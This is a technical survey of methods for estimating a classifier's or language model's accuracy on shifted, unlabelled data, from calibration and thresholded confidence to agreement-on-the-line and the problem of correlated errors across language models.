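A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct, and likewise for every other level *p*:

P(answer is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

If a model is calibrated on the deployment data, its average confidence there equals its accuracy, so the developer can estimate accuracy without labels. But neural networks tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer errors. The paper's preferred remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number *T* before the softmax. The developer chooses the *T* that maximizes the probability of the correct labels on held-out examples. With *T* = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 87% to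 67%. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

A temperature chosen on validation data may not suit other data. Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared many ways of measuring a model's uncertainty and found that this kind of post-hoc calibration falls short on shifted data. Accuracy often drops faster than confidence under shift, so average confidence overestimates accuracy.

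Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the change in confidence instead of its level. Their difference of confidences (DoC) is the average confidence on validation data minus the average confidence on deployment data. In its simplest form, the estimate is

accuracy at deployment ≈ validation accuracy − DoC.

Suppose a model has 80% accuracy and 88% average confidence in validation, and its average confidence falls to 75% at deployment. Using average confidence as the estimate gives 75% accuracy. The difference of confidences (DoC) is 13 points, and subtracting it from validation accuracy gives 67%. This corrects for the 8 points of overconfidence already present in validation, but not for any that the shift adds. If the true accuracy is 60%, overconfidence has grown from 8 to 15 points, and the DoC estimate is 7 points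 too high.

A second version uses regression to predict the drop in accuracy from the drop in average confidence, called the difference of confidences (DoC). Guillory and colleagues fitted the regression on artificially altered ImageNet images and applied it to natural shifts such as sketches and video frames. On the natural shifts, assuming that accuracy would stay at its ImageNet level gave an average error of 23 percentage points. The DoC regression cut prediction error by about 46% compared with other methods. Regressions on standard distances between the two sets of images predicted accuracy on natural shifts less well than average confidence alone.

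### Average Thresholded Confidence

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) counts uncertain answers instead of averaging confidence. It needs a score *s*(*x*) that is higher when the model is more certain about input *x*. Garg and colleagues tried two scores. One is the confidence itself, and the other is the negative entropy, Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ, which is highest when one class has all the probability and lowest when every class has the same. The method has three steps:

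1. Compute the score of every validation example.
2. Choose the threshold *t* at which the share of validation examples below it equals the validation error: P_val(*s*(*x*) < *t*) = P_val(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*).
3. Compute the scores of the unlabelled deployment inputs. The share below *t* is the estimated error: estimated error = P_dep(*s*(*x*) < *t*).

If validation accuracy is 80%, the developer sets a confidence threshold so that 20% of validation examples fall below it. If 35% of deployment inputs fall below that threshold, the predicted deployment accuracy is 65%.

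The accuracy estimate can be correct even if the threshold doesn't cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones. Of 1,000 validation examples, the 200 below the threshold might be 120 errors and 80 correct answers, with another 80 errors above it. The estimate is correct because the number of correct answers below the threshold equals the number of errors above it. It stays correct at deployment as long as these two numbers remain equal, which is a weaker requirement than calibration. Suppose that 350 of 1,000 deployment inputs fall below the threshold and 80 of these are correct answers, but 150 errors lie above it. The model then makes 270 + 150 = 420 errors, and its accuracy is 58% instead of the predicted 65%.

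Garg and colleagues compared the methods on several kinds of shift. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns show results for temperature-scaled models, and ATC uses negative entropy.

| Shift | Average confidence, unscaled | Average confidence, scaled | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to rebuilt test sets and sketches | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
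| ImageNet to artificially corrupted images | 24.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test set | 9.9 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 to artificially corrupted images | 16.5 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images to later years and single regions | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews to new reviewers | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments to those mentioning particular groups | 16.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
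| Nonliving-26 (objects), familiar subtypes | 26.4 | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26 (objects), new subtypes | 41.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Scaled average confidence and DoC give similar results in most rows. This is expected because calibration makes a model's average confidence on the validation data equal its accuracy there, and the two formulas are then the same.

ATC has the smallest error in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large for most decisions. All the methods do much worse on new subtypes. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) shows a likely reason, with examples of networks that confidently misclassify breeds, species and age groups missing from their training data.

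A regression doesn't solve this. Garg and colleagues fitted one for DoC using labelled shifted images of familiar Living-17 subtypes, then applied it to new subtypes. The average error fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's was 10.2 points without using any labels for shifted images. No single score is best for ATC either. On corrupted ImageNet images, its average error was 2.5 points with plain confidence and 4.9 with negative entropy.

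### When a spurious feature makes the model confidently wrong

No estimator works for every shift, so ATC must fail on some. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple case with one reliable feature and one spurious one. For example, suppose a model tells cows from camels by adding a score for the animal's shape and a score for the background. A positive total means cow and a negative total means camel. Grass adds 1 and sand subtracts 1. A cow's shape adds an amount drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 2.2, and a camel's shape subtracts an amount drawn the same way.

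In validation, 10% of the animals stand on the other species' usual background. For a cow on sand, the total lies between −0.8 and 1.2, so the model misclassifies 40% of these photos, or 4% of all photos. It correctly classifies every animal on its usual background. The model's confidence depends on how far the total is from zero, and ATC sets the threshold at a distance of 0.4 because 4% of all photos have totals closer to zero than that.

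Now suppose that half the animals in the deployment photos stand on the unusual background:

| Shape evidence in the new photos | True error | Error predicted by ATC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 2.2, as in validation | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 50% | 0% |

In the first row, the spurious correlation has vanished and ATC is still exactly right. Garg and colleagues proved that this holds for any change in the share of unusual backgrounds, provided the distribution of shape evidence stays the same. In the other rows, the shapes are also harder to see, perhaps because of a poorer camera. With shape evidence of at most 0.6, the total for every cow on sand lies between −0.8 and −0.4. The model calls all of them camels, and its confidence is always above the threshold, so ATC predicts no errors.

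A developer therefore cannot use high confidence on new data as evidence that the model isn't relying on a spurious feature. ATC also tended to underestimate error in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests.

### Dispersion across classes

Later methods also use information that a single confidence score leaves out, such as how widely a model's predictions are spread over the classes. If a model that usually detects tumours in half of its slides suddenly classifies nearly all of them as healthy, something is probably wrong, even if its confidence scores are high.

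Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures of confidence, dispersion or both. The best overall was the nuclear norm. The method puts the model's probabilities into a matrix with one row for each of *n* inputs and one column for each of *k* classes, adds up the matrix's singular values (which measure its extent in independent directions), and divides by √(min(*n*, *k*) × *n*). Take four inputs and two classes:

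| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, two inputs in each class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Certain, all four in one class | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 50% for each class every time | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the nuclear norm distinguishes the first two rows. For fixed models tested on many shifted datasets, its relation to true accuracy had an average R² of 0.984, compared with 0.891 for ATC and 0.865 for DoC. To convert the norm into an accuracy estimate, the developer has to fit a line, for instance on corrupted copies of labelled validation images.

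Deng and colleagues also used the measures to rank different models on the same data. On Camelyon17, where validation accuracy is almost useless, the rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.11 for ATC and 0.77 for the nuclear norm. ATC did better on rebuilt test sets, with a correlation of 0.99 on ImageNet-V2, compared with 0.94 for the nuclear norm.

The nuclear norm is higher when predictions are spread evenly across classes, so it becomes less reliable when some classes are much more common than others. In tests on ImageNet images, this happened once the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. Sepsis occurs in 2% to 7% of hospital encounters, which is a far greater imbalance. Average confidence and DoC remained closely related to accuracy at every level of imbalance tested.

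### Anchors in logit space

Another approach uses the logits directly, because the softmax discards part of their information. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 4, 2 and 0 and logits of 14, 12 and 10 both give 87% confidence. ATC also applies one threshold to all classes, although a model may be reliable at 80% confidence for one class and not for another.

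Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, treat each input's logits as a point in space and learn which regions contain correct answers. They place reference points, called anchors, among the validation examples. Each anchor has a position **a**ᵢ, a strength *p*ᵢ that is positive in regions of correct answers and negative in regions of errors, and a number *v*ᵢ that controls how fast its influence fades. For logits **z**, the total influence is

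Σᵢ *p*ᵢ exp(−*v*ᵢ² dist(**z**, **a**ᵢ)²).

A sigmoid function turns this total into a probability that the answer is correct. Training on validation examples adjusts all three properties of the anchors. If an input is too far from every anchor, ALSA treats the prediction as a random guess and uses a probability of 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of classes. The estimated accuracy is the average probability over the deployment inputs.

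| Shift | ATC error (points) | ALSA error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 to corrupted images | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Digits to digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Office objects to another image source (Office-31) | 41.6 | 7.8 |
| Research papers to later years (ogbn-arxiv) | 25.3 | 1.3 |

ALSA was far better on the shifts where ATC failed badly and somewhat worse on several where ATC already worked. That may be a good tradeoff for a developer who doesn't know what shift to expect. But ALSA also loses information because it measures distance by the angle between logit vectors. It cannot distinguish logits of 4, 2 and 0 from logits of 8, 4 and 0, even though the softmax gives 87% confidence for the first and 98% for the second.

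### A foundation model as a second opinion

All these signals come from the model under test, so a bias in the model can distort the estimate too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, bring in a foundation model, meaning a model trained on broad data for many purposes. Their method, FRAP, uses CLIP or a similar model called SigLIP:

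1. Run both models on the unlabelled deployment images, and choose a temperature for the foundation model that brings its probabilities as close as possible to those of the tested model.
2. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score each image by how well the tested model's probabilities match this average, and apply a threshold chosen on validation data, as in ATC.

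Across 18 combinations of dataset and shift, the average error was 6.5 points with CLIP and 7.3 with SigLIP. ATC averaged about 8.5 points, and the strongest competitor, COTT, averaged 6.7. COTT compares the model's predictions with the expected mix of classes. The CLIP version was the best method on 6 of the 18 combinations.

The gains were largest where the foundation model handled the data better than the tested model did. On new subtypes in Living-17, FRAP with CLIP was off by 5.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the entropy version of ATC. On handwritten digits, FRAP did worse than plain average confidence, with an error of 12.4 points compared with 2.0.

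Li and colleagues also replaced the foundation model with random predictions, and the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below that of ATC. Using CLIP's predictions instead of random ones therefore reduces the error by about 1.6 points on average. The choice of reference model and temperature matters about as much. SigLIP with a fixed temperature had an error of 5.7 points, lower than either version with a learned temperature, but a developer without labels would not know which combination to choose.

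### Entropy Sentinel for language models

A language model's answer may run to hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own probabilities, so there is no single confidence to threshold. Entropy Sentinel, from Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, reduces this record to a few numbers and learns how they relate to correctness:

1. At each token, compute the entropy of the 20 most probable next tokens, which many commercial services report.
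2. Summarise the entropies of the whole answer with statistics such as their mean, maximum and quantiles.
3. Train a small classifier on problem sets with known answers, to predict from these statistics whether an answer is right.
4. Average the predicted probabilities over a new, unlabelled problem set to estimate accuracy on it.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten sets of mathematics and science problems. They trained the classifier on every combination of one to four sets and estimated accuracy on the rest.

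The choice of labelled sets mattered more than the design of the classifier. The median error was 20 to 27 points with one labelled set, depending on the language model, and 6 to 16 points with four. Training on an easy set (GSM8K, which contains school word problems) and a very hard one (OlympiadBench) gave average errors of 3 to 15 points, while training on two sets of medium difficulty gave 9 to 19. With three training sets, errors were lowest when the language model solved roughly 40% to 65% of the training problems. If it solves nearly all of them, the classifier has too few failures to learn from.

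A simpler method often did better than the standard Entropy Sentinel classifier. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro adapted ATC by setting a threshold on a single statistic. When that statistic was the maximum entropy, the median error over all choices of labelled sets was 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. When the labelled sets were the easy and very hard ones, both methods had a median error of 9 points.

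The classifier can learn from graded scores as well as from right and wrong answers. To test this on real chat requests, the researchers had another language model score the answers from 1 to 10. They then trained the classifier on ten of 11 categories of request and predicted the average score for the remaining one, repeating this for each category. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.79 to 0.91 for four of the nine models. For the other five it ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few categories. Good estimates on science problems did not guarantee good ones on chat, and the researchers could not explain the difference between models. A developer would have to check the method on each model, and retrain the classifier after changing the prompt format or the sampling temperature, since both affect entropy.

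### Perplexity can favour the less accurate model

Developers often compare versions of a language model by perplexity, which also depends on confidence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave each correct token. Lower is better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of 100% has a perplexity of 1. Unlike the estimators above, perplexity can't be calculated without knowing the correct output.

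Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence *c* every time. If its accuracy is *a*, the logarithm of its perplexity is

−*a* log *c* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *c*).

A model with 70% accuracy and 60% confidence has a perplexity of 1.88. One with 80% accuracy and 99% confidence has a perplexity of 2.53, because each confident mistake raises perplexity sharply. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity would therefore favour the less accurate one. At 99% confidence, the second model would need an accuracy of about 86% to match the first model's perplexity.

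The researchers then looked for such reversals during training. They trained a small network to tell whether a string of up to 16 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of up to 16 digits, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate checkpoint on these long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

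Perplexity can hide errors as well as exaggerate them. Suppose a model copying a 1,000-token text gives 999 of the correct tokens a probability of 99.9% each, but gives the remaining one only 1% and writes a different token. The copy is wrong, yet the perplexity of the correct text is about 1.006. Veličković and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of language models, if a model confidently copies one sufficiently long string, it miscopies a similar string with almost the same perplexity. They observed this in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with strings of zeros ending in a single 1.

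The odd-or-even task is artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often perplexity misranks checkpoints in ordinary use. But computing perplexity requires the correct outputs, so where each answer is either right or wrong, a developer can use those same outputs to measure accuracy directly.

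## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

A developer without labels for the deployment data can train a second model and count how often the two models disagree. At least one model is wrong whenever they disagree, but both may make the same mistake when they agree, so the disagreement rate alone doesn't determine the error rate. For example, two models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs never disagree if their mistakes are identical, and disagree on 20% of inputs if they are never wrong on the same input.

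### Disagreement between two training runs

In practice, disagreement is often near the middle of this range, where it equals the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, 2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. They compared each pair's answers on held-out images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so a pair that disagreed on 10% of images would usually have an error rate of 10% to 13%. For pairs trained on separate halves of the data, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate.

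Jiang and colleagues proved that the expected disagreement between two training runs of the same network equals their expected error on any data for which the runs are calibrated, including shifted data. They call this the Generalization Disagreement Equality. Runs are calibrated if the share of them that choose each class, treated as a probability, matches how often that class is correct. For example, if 70% of runs call a certain kind of photo a cat and 30% call it a dog, then 70% of such photos really show cats and 30% show dogs. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, and two random runs disagree with the same probability.

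If only half of those photos show cats, the error rises to 50% while the disagreement stays at 42%. The estimate is therefore only as good as the calibration on the new data, which can't be measured without labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason. They also show that the expected disagreement equals the error implied by the runs' combined probabilities, so it is closely related to average confidence. In their experiments, calibration got worse as disagreement increased, even on in-distribution data. This makes the calibration condition least reliable when a model is performing poorly, which is when a developer most needs the estimate.

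The equality still holds under some shifts. Jiang and colleagues tested it on PACS, which shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For pretrained networks, it approximately held in nine of the 12 shifts from one style to another. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

### Agreement on the line

Baek and colleagues found a way to use agreement even when it doesn't equal accuracy. For two models *h* and *h*′, agreement is the share of inputs that get the same answer from both:

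Agr(*h*, *h*′) = P(*h*(*x*) = *h*′(*x*)).

They measured it on validation data and on shifted data for pairs drawn from hundreds of neural networks, covering more than 20 shifts. They then plotted each pair as a point on probit scales, next to the usual plot of ID and OOD accuracy, and observed three regularities:

1. When OOD accuracy is close to a linear function of ID accuracy (an R² of at least 0.95), OOD agreement is also close to a linear function of ID agreement.
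2. In those cases, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. When the linear relation is weak for accuracy (an R² of at most 0.75), it is also weak for agreement.

| Shift | Slope: accuracy, agreement | Intercept: accuracy, agreement | R²: accuracy, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, 0.857 | −0.216, −0.205 | 0.999, 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, 0.839 | −0.287, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 |
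| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, 0.972 | −0.309, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 to images with fog | 0.834, 0.870 | −0.228, −0.239 | 0.995, 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to images with snow | 0.762, 0.766 | −0.289, −0.266 | 0.974, 0.974 |
| Satellite images (fMoW-WILDS) | 0.952, 0.954 | −0.163, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 |
| Tumour detection (Camelyon17) | 0.373, 0.381 | 0.046, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700, 0.411 | −0.037, −0.094 | 0.738, 0.424 |

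The second regularity is surprising because it held even for pairs of poor networks. One might expect a match only between very accurate networks, since a model's agreement with a perfect classifier is its accuracy. The match also held across different architectures, which the calibration argument doesn't cover. Baek and colleagues left the explanation open, but found that the match was specific to neural networks. Random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods followed the same accuracy line as the networks, and their agreement was sometimes also linear, but with a different slope and intercept.

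The agreement and accuracy lines match worst for CIFAR-10.2. A validation accuracy of 95% has a probit value of 1.645. For a model with that accuracy, the agreement line gives 0.839 × 1.645 − 0.226 = 1.154, or about 88% accuracy on the new images. The accuracy line gives 0.768 × 1.645 − 0.287 = 0.976, or about 84%. A developer relying on agreement would expect about 12% error, but the error would be about 16%, a third higher.

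Among the six shifts with strong fits, only CIFAR-10.2 had a statistically significant difference in slope. But the small differences in the other five are in the same direction. At 95% validation accuracy, their agreement lines lie above their accuracy lines by about 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, so a cautious developer would treat an estimate from agreement as slightly optimistic.

### ALine-S and ALine-D

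Baek and colleagues turned the pattern into two estimators. The simpler one, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled validation data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the validation data and on unlabelled OOD data.
3. Fit a line to the pairs by least squares: Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + *b*.
4. Apply the same line to each model's accuracy: estimated OOD accuracy = Φ(*a* × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + *b*).

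ALine-S uses a model's behaviour on the new data only through the fitted line, so two models with equal validation accuracy always get the same estimate. ALine-D also takes account of how much each model agrees with the others on the new data. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, then *b* can be eliminated, which leaves one equation for each pair of models:

½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(*h*)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(*h*′))] = Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD(*h*, *h*′)) + *a* × {½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(*h*)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(*h*′))] − Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID(*h*, *h*′))}.

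Every term on the right side of the equation is known. With *n* models, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 equations for *n* unknown OOD accuracies, which ALine-D estimates by least squares. It needs at least three models because two models give only one equation for two unknowns.

For example, suppose that models A, B and C have probit validation accuracies of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2. The probit values of their agreement are:

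| Pair | Validation data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| B and C | 1.1 | 0.68 |

The best line through these three points has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.18. For A and C, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.90 + 0.8 × (1.4 − 1.3) = 0.98. The other two pairs give 1.00 and 0.84, and solving the three equations gives the last column below.

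| Model | Validation accuracy | ALine-S estimate | ALine-D estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.5% | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| B | 91.9% | 82.6% | 80.5% |
| C | 88.5% | 78.2% | 79.4% |

A and C agree on the new data a little more often than the line predicts, and B agrees with both a little less often. ALine-D therefore raises the estimates for A and C and lowers the one for B.

Baek and colleagues compared both estimators with several others, including ATC and one that uses disagreement directly as the error rate. The table shows the average difference between estimated and true OOD accuracy, in percentage points.

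| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Microscope images of cells (RxRx1) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

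On the first five shifts, the ALine estimators and ATC are about equally accurate on average. ATC tends to give poor estimates for models that do badly on the new data, while ALine-D works about as well for weak models as for strong ones. This difference matters if the developer wants to find out whether a model has failed.

Training dozens of networks to evaluate one would take a lot of compute, but saved checkpoints from a single training run can replace them. Baek and colleagues saved one network's predictions every five epochs on CIFAR-10 and another's every epoch on ImageNet. ALine-D used only these predictions to estimate accuracy, with an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNet-V2.

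### Agreement as a warning sign

The third regularity lets a developer check for a line before relying on it. On Camelyon17, where models with equal validation accuracy differ widely at the new hospital, the R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. On iWildCam, the values were 0.74 and 0.42. A developer with unlabelled scans from the new hospital could compute the agreement R², see that it is low, and conclude that validation accuracy is probably a poor guide there. Confidence-based methods such as ATC have no comparable check.

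ALine-D still had the lowest error of the four estimators on both datasets, at around five points, although plain average confidence had a slightly lower error on iWildCam (4.5 points). Baek and colleagues could not explain why ALine-D works when the line is missing.

Agreement depends only on the inputs and the models, so a straight agreement plot doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Suppose a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis but its patients stay the same. Any two models will agree as often as before and the plot will be perfectly straight, but their accuracy may have changed a lot. The check therefore can't detect a pure concept shift, as Garg and colleagues' impossibility result implies.

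### Fine-tuned foundation models

Accuracy usually falls on new data, but agreement between models falls with it only if the models make different mistakes. Networks trained from scratch for a long time tend to do this. Briefly fine-tuned copies of one foundation model may instead make the same mistakes, because they start from the same weights and stay close to them.

Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways of making copies of a model differ: starting the last layer from different random weights, changing the order of the training data, and training each copy on a random 10% of the data. For images, they trained a new last layer on CLIP's frozen features. For text, they fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, two small language models.

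Only random last layers reliably produced matching lines for accuracy and agreement. With the other two methods, agreement still followed a line, but the line was close to the diagonal because the copies agreed almost as often on new data as on old. ALine therefore predicts too small a drop in accuracy. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 55% for a true accuracy of 50% counts as an error of 10%.

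| Source of variety | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (MNLI to SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random last layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Data order | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Data subset | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

The choice of method matters most when the rest of the network is frozen. When fine-tuning changes all the weights, the copies become different from each other whichever method is used, and all three methods worked for a network trained from scratch for up to 200 epochs. A developer could easily pick the wrong method, since running the same fine-tuning script with different data orders is an obvious way to get several models.

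Copies of different foundation models can also be combined. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned 11 language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families on the same tasks, and all of them fell on one accuracy line with a matching agreement line. Image models with different pretraining, however, often follow different lines. The researchers suspect that the language models shared a line because their pretraining data were more alike.

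They then compared ALine-D with ATC, using random last layers for images and a mixture of base models for text. Errors are again percentages of the true score. The first five shifts passed the check for an agreement R² above 0.95, and the other four failed.

| Shift | R² for agreement | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | above 0.95 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | above 0.95 | 8.4 | 3.0 |
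| Office objects to product photos | above 0.95 | 14.6 | 84.2 |
| Questions on Wikipedia to questions on Reddit posts | above 0.95 | 3.6 | 19.1 |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI to SNLI | above 0.95 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 to blurred images | 0.93 | 66.0 | 25.5 |
| ImageNet to blurred images | 0.87 | 74.2 | 16.0 |
| iWildCam | 0.85 | 22.1 | 37.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 10.1 | 6.5 |

ALine-D did much better than ATC on several shifts that passed, but ATC was more accurate on 11 of the 12 that failed. A sensible rule for fine-tuned models would therefore be to use ALine where the agreement points lie very close to a line and ATC elsewhere. The threshold has to be strict, because a shift with an R² of 0.93 had one of the largest errors. R² also doesn't indicate how large the error will be, since Camelyon17 had the lowest R² and one of the smaller errors.

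The method may be of little use for language models that are prompted without fine-tuning. When Saxena and colleagues prompted successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 7B, the linear relation was weak for both accuracy and agreement. They left long-form answers for future work. Agreement is harder to measure for such answers because two correct ones rarely match word for word.

### When models share their errors

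Agreement overstates accuracy when models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of validation examples. They make the same mistake on 5% of examples, and each is wrong alone on another 5%, so they disagree on 10%, which equals each model's error rate. At deployment, both models rely on a spurious feature that is now misleading, so they make the same mistake on 20% of inputs, and each is wrong alone on another 10%. Each model's accuracy falls to 70%, but they still agree on 80% of inputs, so disagreement gives an estimated error of 20% instead of the true 30%. ALine-S also overestimates accuracy here, because any agreement line through this pair predicts 80% deployment accuracy for a model with 90% validation accuracy.

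Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong, to avoid counting agreement on correct answers.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed among wrong answers |
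|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On both leaderboards, pairs of models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

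Some developers avoid labelling by using a strong model, the judge, to produce the answer key. They estimate a weaker model's accuracy as its rate of agreement with the judge. Kim and colleagues tested this on Helm and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. This happened because a wrong answer was marked as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Judges underestimated models better than themselves, since correct answers were marked as wrong on questions the judge had got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend using some true labels to check the error for each pair of judge and model.

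Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model makes all of the better model's errors.

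Some shared errors can be detected without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, both have accepted a false claim. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that this cannot be distinguished from agreement on the truth without labels. They tested 15 open-weight models, correcting for a tendency to answer "yes" too often. On three datasets, the median share of jointly accepted claims that were false ranged from 8% to 37%, but the share that contradictions revealed to be false was only 2% to 11%. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements, less than 3% of jointly accepted claims were false.

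Using models from different families helped little. In tests that read each model's verdict from its internal activations, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because much of that overlap would occur by chance at these error rates, even if the errors were independent.

More recent models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure seems to be an average over questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the pairwise rates on Helm. A few of the hardest questions were also unfair, for instance because they referred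 to a document the models hadn't received.

A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A developer who used the majority answer in place of labels would have underestimated the best model's accuracy, because that model would have been marked wrong wherever it was right and the majority was wrong.

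Models may also be growing more alike on tasks that have no right answer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models to pick the most important sentences in 120 web documents, and compared their choices with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. They measured how far the overlap exceeded what sentence position and length would predict. This excess was 0.04 for two readers, 0.056 for two models from 2024 and 0.178 for two models from 2026. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but only to about the level of agreement between two readers. The study measures similarity of judgement, not error, but it suggests that a given level of agreement may be weaker evidence of accuracy for two new models than for two old ones.

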